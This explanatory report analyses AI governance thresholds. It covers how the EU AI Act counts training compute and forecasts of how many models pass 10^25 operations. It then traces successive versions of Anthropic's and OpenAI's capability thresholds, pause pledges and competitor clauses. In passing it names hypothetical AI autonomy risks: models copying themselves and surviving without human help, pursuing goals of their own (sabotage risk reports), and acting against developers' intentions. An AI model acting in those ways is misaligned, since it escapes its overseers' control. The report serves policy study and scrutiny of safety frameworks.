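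*Training Compute Thresholds* compared the two methods on 23 sets of figures and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. One method could put a model at 8.5 × 10^24 operations and the other at 1.19 × 10^25. The paper therefore proposes requiring developers to report both figures and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is just above 10^25. The Commission instead accepts a single estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25.

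These errors matter little for a model like Llama 3.1, but a company whose model is near the threshold could face very different duties depending on which method it chose.

### What belongs in the total

Using either formula requires agreement on which computations count as training. The Act's preamble includes all activities before release that are "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", including generating artificial training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposed a narrower rule, under which developers would count only computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces material specific to that model. The Commission adopted parts of this rule but differed from it on several items.

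| Computation | Joint Research Centre study | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Writing artificial training text that stays private | Mostly leave out | Count, including text later thrown away |
| Writing artificial text that anyone can download | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a larger model that a smaller one learns from | Leave out | Leave out |
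| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Several models combined into one mixture-of-experts model | Count only the largest | Count all |

When a model learns from its own attempts, the treatment of artificial data can determine whether the model reaches the threshold. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would omit more than 99 per cent of the computation. Both the study and the guidelines would also count the operations used to choose moves, which matters because developers now train language models in a similar way.

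Excluding the larger "parent" models used in distillation is harder to defend on capability grounds. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, which then generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller one. If the large model uses 400 billion parameters per token, generating that text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated text, adds 1.8 × 10^24. The small model's official total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold, although its abilities depend heavily on the large model's training.

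Counting the parent's training in full would also be misleading, because one large model might help train fifty small ones, and each would be assigned more than 5 × 10^25 operations even if it had learned very little. The study adds that there is no known way to calculate what share of a parent's training a given improvement represents. The guidelines treat a company's later development of its own model as part of the same model, which might bring some of its distilled versions under the duties. For a rival's distilled model, the guidelines rely on designation.

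### How many models pass the threshold

The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the models with systemic risk as the work of a handful of companies. The number of these models has grown quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. The figure for late 2026 must be considerably higher, but nobody can give it exactly, because most developers do not publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

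To forecast the total, Kumar and Manning assume that the compute used for AI worldwide will grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assign 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

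| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These totals cover all models released. The number with EU duties could be lower, because some Chinese models may never reach the European market, image generators may not count as general-purpose, and a developer can try to rebut the presumption. But the forecast's database includes only notable models, so it misses some lesser-known ones. The forecast also depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest training run uses half of a year's compute, only one or two developers can work at that scale, while twenty could if it uses 5 per cent.

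*Training Compute Thresholds* gives much less certain projections, even for the near future. They range from 25 to about 2,000 models above 10^25 operations for the year to August 2026. The researchers worried that the Commission's staff could not examine hundreds of models properly. By then, the threshold would mostly capture models that were no longer advanced, although it was chosen to single out the most advanced ones.

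### Cheaper training and longer thinking

The threshold captures more and more models that lag behind the leading ones, and it may also miss more dangerous models. This proxy drift has several causes.

Better methods and data let DeepSeek-V3 rival leading American models with a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a smaller example. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers then raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data. The fine-tuning took only about 2 per cent as much compute as the model's original training. However, a small model that does well on one kind of problem usually lacks the flexibility of a large one.

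Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, has a similar effect. DeepSeek's R1 became much better at mathematics and programming than V3 after modest extra training. The guidelines count every operation equally, but one used for reinforcement learning may add more to a model's reasoning ability than one used for training on more web pages.

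The largest shift is in the compute a model uses to answer, which no training total includes. A reasoning model often answers better if it writes out more reasoning first. A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations and a long one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. The training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases, and a billion of the long answers would exceed it.

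Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-4.5 came from a very large initial training run. OpenAI had since found that it could get more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but Epoch argued that OpenAI could not yet scale up reinforcement learning enough to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests.

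This is good evidence that compute can rank two models in the wrong order even when the same company made both. It is weaker evidence against the 10^25 threshold, because GPT-5 very probably passed it too. OpenAI's GPT-4o had already taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, according to the database that Kumar and Manning used. Epoch also presented the drop as temporary and expected OpenAI's next major model to use more training compute again.

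### Hooker, Ord and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to identify dangerous models. She noted, for example, that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released a year earlier. By the parameter method, Llama 3 had used about a fifth as much training compute. If governments use compute at all, she recommended that they adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk.

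Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focused on reasoning models in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model below the threshold can perform like one well above it if it computes for longer when it answers. Regulators can't fix this by adding that later compute to the total, because the amount depends on how much each user is willing to pay and isn't known when training ends. Ord also noted that developers can use long reasoning internally to produce training material for the next model.

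Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but they would accept much of this. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They argue that compute still correlates with capability and is a better first filter than the alternatives, mainly for the practical reasons that led lawmakers to choose it. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but choosing which models to test requires a first filter.

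The two sides differ mainly over how strong the correlation has to be. Hooker's comparison between Llama and Falcon shows that a well-trained small model can beat an older, poorly trained large one, but not that the best models at a given time come from small training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a set of 231 language models in which those from larger training runs clearly tended to predict text better. But it adds that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and a regulator worried about biological weapons cares about a few particular tasks. Heim was one of the study's four authors, so it is not independent support for his earlier paper.

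Ord's objection is harder to answer because it concerns something the measurement leaves out altogether. A defender of the threshold can reply that long reasoning helps most when the underlying model is already good, and that making such a model has usually taken a lot of training compute. The study similarly describes sufficient initial training as a necessary foundation. But DeepSeek's models suggest that 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, can provide that foundation.

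It is debatable whether the AI Act uses compute as a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense. Crossing the threshold triggers all the systemic-risk duties at once, not just an inquiry. But the first duty is to assess the model, and how much the developer must do afterwards depends on the results. If a harmless model is wrongly included, its developer can rebut the presumption, but a dangerous model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission notices it and acts. Drift that leaves dangerous models below the threshold is therefore a more serious problem than drift that brings harmless ones above it.

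### Aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of trying to track a fixed level of ability. It also recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and having the Commission review it twice a year. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would need to roughly double at each review.

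The threshold could be updated automatically by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which fits the target well and would leave the Commission with a manageable number of cases. The rule also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models.

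A moving threshold, though, can exempt models that have become no safer. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, so that the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then completes a run ten times larger, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the duties immediately stop applying to every model between the two figures. The study's justification is that society adapts to older models and develops defences against them. That may be true of fraud or spam, but it is much less obvious for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

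The study also concedes that leading laboratories could influence a moving threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs, and that companies would find it harder to plan. Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 hardly matters at 10^25, but a threshold of 10^26 could cover GPT-4.5 and miss GPT-5, the more capable model. A higher threshold leaves less room for error in identifying the models it is meant to cover, so the Commission would have to rely more on designation.

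### Avoidance, enforcement and the unchanged number

A developer that wanted to avoid the EU duties could train a smaller model, choose methods that add less to the official count, or report a false total. There is no public evidence that any developer has done any of these things to stay below 10^25. A cluster of models just under the threshold would be a warning sign, as the cluster of French firms with 49 employees was. But outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and only dozens of models are near that size, so a modest cluster would be very hard to detect.

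*Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that regulators could catch false reports by comparing the two counting methods, checking energy use, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The last check would also catch some honest developers with better training methods, but those may be the developers a regulator should look at. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer used, but about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe.

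The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include most of the 30 or so that Kumar and Manning counted.

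By late November 2026, no fine, successful rebuttal or designation of a model below the threshold had been widely reported under these articles. The first four months of enforcement therefore provide little evidence of how well the presumption works. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. This would let outsiders see which developers consider themselves covered.

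The threshold has not changed. According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, 10^25 was an "initial threshold" for the Commission to adjust as methods and hardware improved. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary, by a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but not Article 51, and the official text still gave 10^25 in late November.

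The Commission may have good reasons to wait. Like California's reviewers, its officials first have to decide whether the threshold should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. The Act supports both approaches, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but justifies the duties by the harm a model could do to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

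## Capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Since September 2023, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has instead tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic writes the policy, tests its own models against it and can amend it, and had published nine versions by July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. Eleven others have followed, and lawmakers drew on these frameworks for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

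### The 2023 pass mark

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which the US government uses for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for harmless systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, including Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

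Only the autonomy part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) had a numeric threshold. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads through unprotected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low. A model that fails 93 per cent of the time still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that if a model could do something occasionally, its developers could probably make it do so reliably with a little more work.

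*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that what passing half the tasks means for society is hard to tell. It favors thresholds stated as absolute risk, such as an added 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe. Absolute risk is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure a probability that small, while anyone with the test results can count the tasks passed.

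### Testing at every fourfold increase

A company can't test a model continuously while training it, so the model might reach a dangerous level of capability between tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months.

Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation. If a company trains a new model with twice as many operations as its last one and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. In practice, Anthropic estimated it from the model's performance, such as how well it predicted text.

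The tests were also supposed to give a warning before the danger point, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the two. Suppose the warning comes at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger starts at 6. A test at 0.9 units gives no warning, so training continues until the next test, after a fourfold increase to 3.6 units. That test gives the warning, and Anthropic can stop before the model reaches 6. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the model would reach 7.2 units before the next test.

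Anthropic later estimated that effective compute for leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes less than five months, and the whole buffer lasts about six months.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available method could predict it with confidence.

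The three-day delay probably harmed nobody, but outsiders could easily tell that Anthropic had missed its deadline. They would have struggled to identify a comparable breach if Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly". Anthropic responded by extending the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

### Thresholds described in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the pass mark with capability thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability and the safeguards it requires. A model would reach the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

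The two-to-eight-hour tasks became a checkpoint that would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities required ASL-3. The 2023 policy had already called the five tasks placeholders. But the company removed the only numeric trigger for stronger safeguards before any of its models had reached it.

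The weapons threshold is much harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic would compare what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model against what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It admitted it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold. It kept a list of specific worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government safety institutes but not the public.

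The 2024 version set a stricter burden of proof, requiring Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold or else act as though the model had passed it. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the burden shifts to the developer only after a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

### Rule-out tests

A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is clearly below a threshold. Suppose that making a certain weapon takes four steps and that a novice would need the model's help with each of them. If a test shows that the model can't help with the second step, that is enough to rule out the danger. If the model can help with the second step, the novice might still fail at the third, so the model isn't necessarily dangerous, but the developer needs other evidence that it is safe.

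As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer has less evidence on which to base a safety argument. It can design harder tests or run trials with human volunteers, but these take longer and are harder to interpret. Anthropic foresaw in 2024 that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was near a threshold nor rule it out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets a threshold, CBRN-3, for models that could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards required at that threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had reached it. It could no longer rule this out for biology, as it had for its earlier models, so as a precaution it treated Opus 4 as past the threshold.

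The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, the main downsides were that some students and researchers had legitimate questions blocked and that Anthropic spent more on security. Weaker safeguards might have contributed to a catastrophe if the model was dangerous, so someone who accepts Anthropic's view of the stakes would easily choose the stronger ones.

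Precaution was also practical because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. The next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help a state programme with expert staff. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had not yet specified them. Treating a model as past CBRN-4 could therefore have meant withholding it from customers, possibly for a long time.

### When the AI research threshold became hard to rule out

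At first, Anthropic could use a simple test to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. A model that could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours could not replace a researcher either. Once a model could do such tasks, Anthropic had to assess the full threshold, by then called AI R&D-4. It had to judge whether the model could do everything a junior researcher does, including work that is hard to turn into a test.

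In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One source of evidence was a survey asking its staff whether the model could replace a junior colleague. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But they also work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and they can interpret "replace" differently.

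If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised such an analysis, called a sabotage risk report, for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of what the threshold required while maintaining that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. This approach was less strict than its treatment of Opus 4, but it depended less on the uncertain judgement of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

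### What happened to the pledge to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

| Version | What triggers action | What Anthropic promised to do if its safeguards were not ready |
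|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The model passes half the autonomy tasks, or shows warning signs of catastrophic misuse | Pause training |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic can't show that the model is well below a threshold | Use equivalent temporary measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete it; train nothing as capable until security is ready |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic judges that the model has reached a threshold | Publish its assessment of the risks and benefits; delay only in certain competitive situations |

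Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has good safeguards. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

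That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose five competitors are near the frontier and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of showing that its safeguards are strong. All five would do so only about 33 per cent of the time, so the second promise would not apply in about two cases out of three. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which was already true and gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

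Version 3.0 adds two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the models the company offers to the public and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, Anthropic must state whether it thinks its models have crossed any threshold, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from competitors' models, it needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of Anthropic's safety policy.

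The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to report on whether it meets them. By April 2026 it had met two, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A company can launch projects without achieving much, so the more detailed goals that replaced the first of these should be more informative.

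### Did Anthropic move the line?

Anthropic justified the change with a collective-action argument that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

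Critics charge that Anthropic changed a limit when it began to constrain the company. The timing gives them some support, and version 3.0 of the policy was not the first case. In March 2025, seven weeks before releasing Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below, though the same update added the CBRN-4 threshold. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

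Anthropic had a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that helping novices make weapons becomes catastrophic when large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it set the standard. A company that revises its requirements just before it has to meet them will have trouble persuading outsiders that the deadline played no part.

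The timing of version 3.0 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4 that month, but that threshold required ASL-3 security and a written analysis, so crossing it should not have forced a pause. Higher thresholds were a bigger problem because they required security that could stop a government from stealing the model.

Anthropic weakened its promises for models that help expert weapons teams. In 2025, it expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards. In version 3.0 of the policy, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and moves the tougher security to its recommendations for the industry.

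The earlier pledge to pause also had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote in the 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception the normal arrangement.

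GovAI cautiously defends the rewrite, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises the company wouldn't keep. That is right if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway, because employees and governments might have relied on it. But a public pledge is also embarrassing to break, and without one, an employee who thinks the company should stop has less to cite. GovAI adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Some companies that might have copied a pledge to pause may now copy the conditional one.

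### The thresholds in force since July 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. Version 3.4 (2026) has been in force since 8 July, and its two weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons but no longer radiological or nuclear ones.

The lower threshold is much like CBRN-3. It covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models.

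The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic's example of a well-funded team is one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and it uses "few" to mean something like hundreds.

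In the February version, a model reached the upper threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team. Now it has to substitute for an expert, which is a higher bar. But the current version includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the February version concerned far worse ones, so the bar is lower in that respect. Anthropic says it made the revision to track the threat more closely. The new wording is more specific, but deciding whether a model can substitute for a leading weapons scientist still takes a lot of judgement, because nobody can safely run the whole experiment.

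A model can reach the AI research threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, even if it costs up to five times as much as they do. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to AI doing the research.

### Estimating a doubling of progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress means fitting two years of growth into one, which squares the annual growth factor. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would instead grow 81-fold. Anthropic used a 35-fold annual rate in 2024, which gives 35², or about 1,200, and rounded the result to 1,000.

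To estimate the pace, Anthropic has to compare recent progress with a baseline. Until early 2026, the baseline was the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It is now either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Suppose an index combining many benchmarks used to rise by 12 points a year, with a new model every four months. The threshold is then double that, 24 points a year, or 8 per model. A single gain of 8 points is weak evidence, because even at the old pace three successive models might gain 2, 7 and 3. Three gains of 8 in a row would be much better evidence, but by then a year would have passed at the faster pace. If the fastest earlier stretch had been 16 points a year, the threshold would be 32, and the same three gains would fall short.

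Anthropic can also act if it expects a doubling that it hasn't yet observed. This could give it an earlier warning, as the sixfold buffer was meant to do, but the decision would then rest on a forecast instead of a measurement.

Even a clear doubling doesn't count if something else caused it. In Anthropic's example, normal growth is ninefold, from three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient. Growth could reach 81-fold in different ways.

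| Case | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| The company buys far more chips | 27× | 3× | 81× |
| Research speeds up | 3× | 27× | 81× |

The second case would not normally meet the threshold, because the company just spent more. The third might, but the company may also have hired more researchers or had a lucky breakthrough. To separate these causes, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. As its researchers use AI for more of their work, it has less recent experience of working without AI to base that estimate on.

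Surveys of how much AI speeds up individual researchers don't settle whether the threshold has been met. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. The difference can be large. Going from threefold to 27-fold annual growth in efficiency means making three years' progress in one, since 27 is 3³. If a shortage of chips for experiments means that research speeds up only with the square root of labour, tripling its speed takes nine times as much labour. Doubling the staff's productivity would then speed up research by about 41 per cent and raise total growth from ninefold to about fourteenfold.

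The square root is an assumption, and a different one would greatly change the answer. An AI company could therefore report that its researchers get twice as much done and still be far from the threshold. It could also be closer than it thinks if AI helps most with whatever was holding the research back.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a model has reached the threshold, and they have some reason to decide that it has not. Under version 3.0, an outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. An amendment in late April reduced the problem by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report.

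## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the chief executive also has the final say on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In 2026, the company delayed parts of a model's development, then placed the model at its highest capability level and released it soon afterwards. Researchers can use this case to check whether OpenAI's thresholds changed any decisions. Google DeepMind adds an alert that should go off before a model reaches a threshold.

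### High and Critical

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability and describes two levels for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

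| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
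| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Matches a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" |

OpenAI requires security controls for any High model. For the first two kinds of ability, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High cyber ability needs further safeguards before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, in case it acts against its developers' intentions.

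OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them. In April 2025, it still had not specified those safeguards. It promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

The one-fifth figure is the closest thing to a numeric threshold in these definitions. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also last several months. If that means three months, OpenAI will have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time a model meets the definition. OpenAI therefore calls the figure a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, has no numeric threshold.

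For the other levels, OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as expert assessments or laboratory studies, before making a "holistic judgment". The framework does not list the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework also omits the details of the tests.

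OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the group's advice or act without it, though the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### If a competitor releases a risky model

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

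A company could easily meet the last condition while failing the one about overall risk. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 50 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. OpenAI could loosen its own to 80 per cent and still stop far more than the competitor. But if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models would succeed 60 per cent of the time instead of 52.5 per cent. If the competitor's model had no safeguards, that person would succeed anyway and loosening OpenAI's would make no difference, so the clause is easiest to defend in that case.

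OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A higher baseline could make weaker safeguards look acceptable, and the framework requires no special announcement in that case.

Anthropic had a similar exception before it changed its pledge to pause so that it depended on competitors' behaviour. OpenAI did not invoke its exception in the posts explaining its decisions on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level.

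### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 eight weeks earlier.

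OpenAI had warned in June that upcoming models might reach the High threshold in biology, and had started strengthening its safeguards. It could therefore release ChatGPT agent with those safeguards active. The threshold changed the conditions of the release, but there is no sign that it caused a delay.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports scores leading up to the first High designation in cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into test systems, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. In December, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High.

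GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This was again a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The rise in scores probably influenced the decision, but outsiders could not have used the scores to predict it, because they did not know whether High began at 80 per cent, at 95 per cent or at no particular score.

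OpenAI described this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 for complying with Californian and European law. The company said it had treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. The document reuses the High and Critical cyber definitions as its second and third risk tiers. Its definition of harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the scale in the Preparedness Framework. The two documents therefore use the same capability definitions for disasters of very different sizes.

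### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

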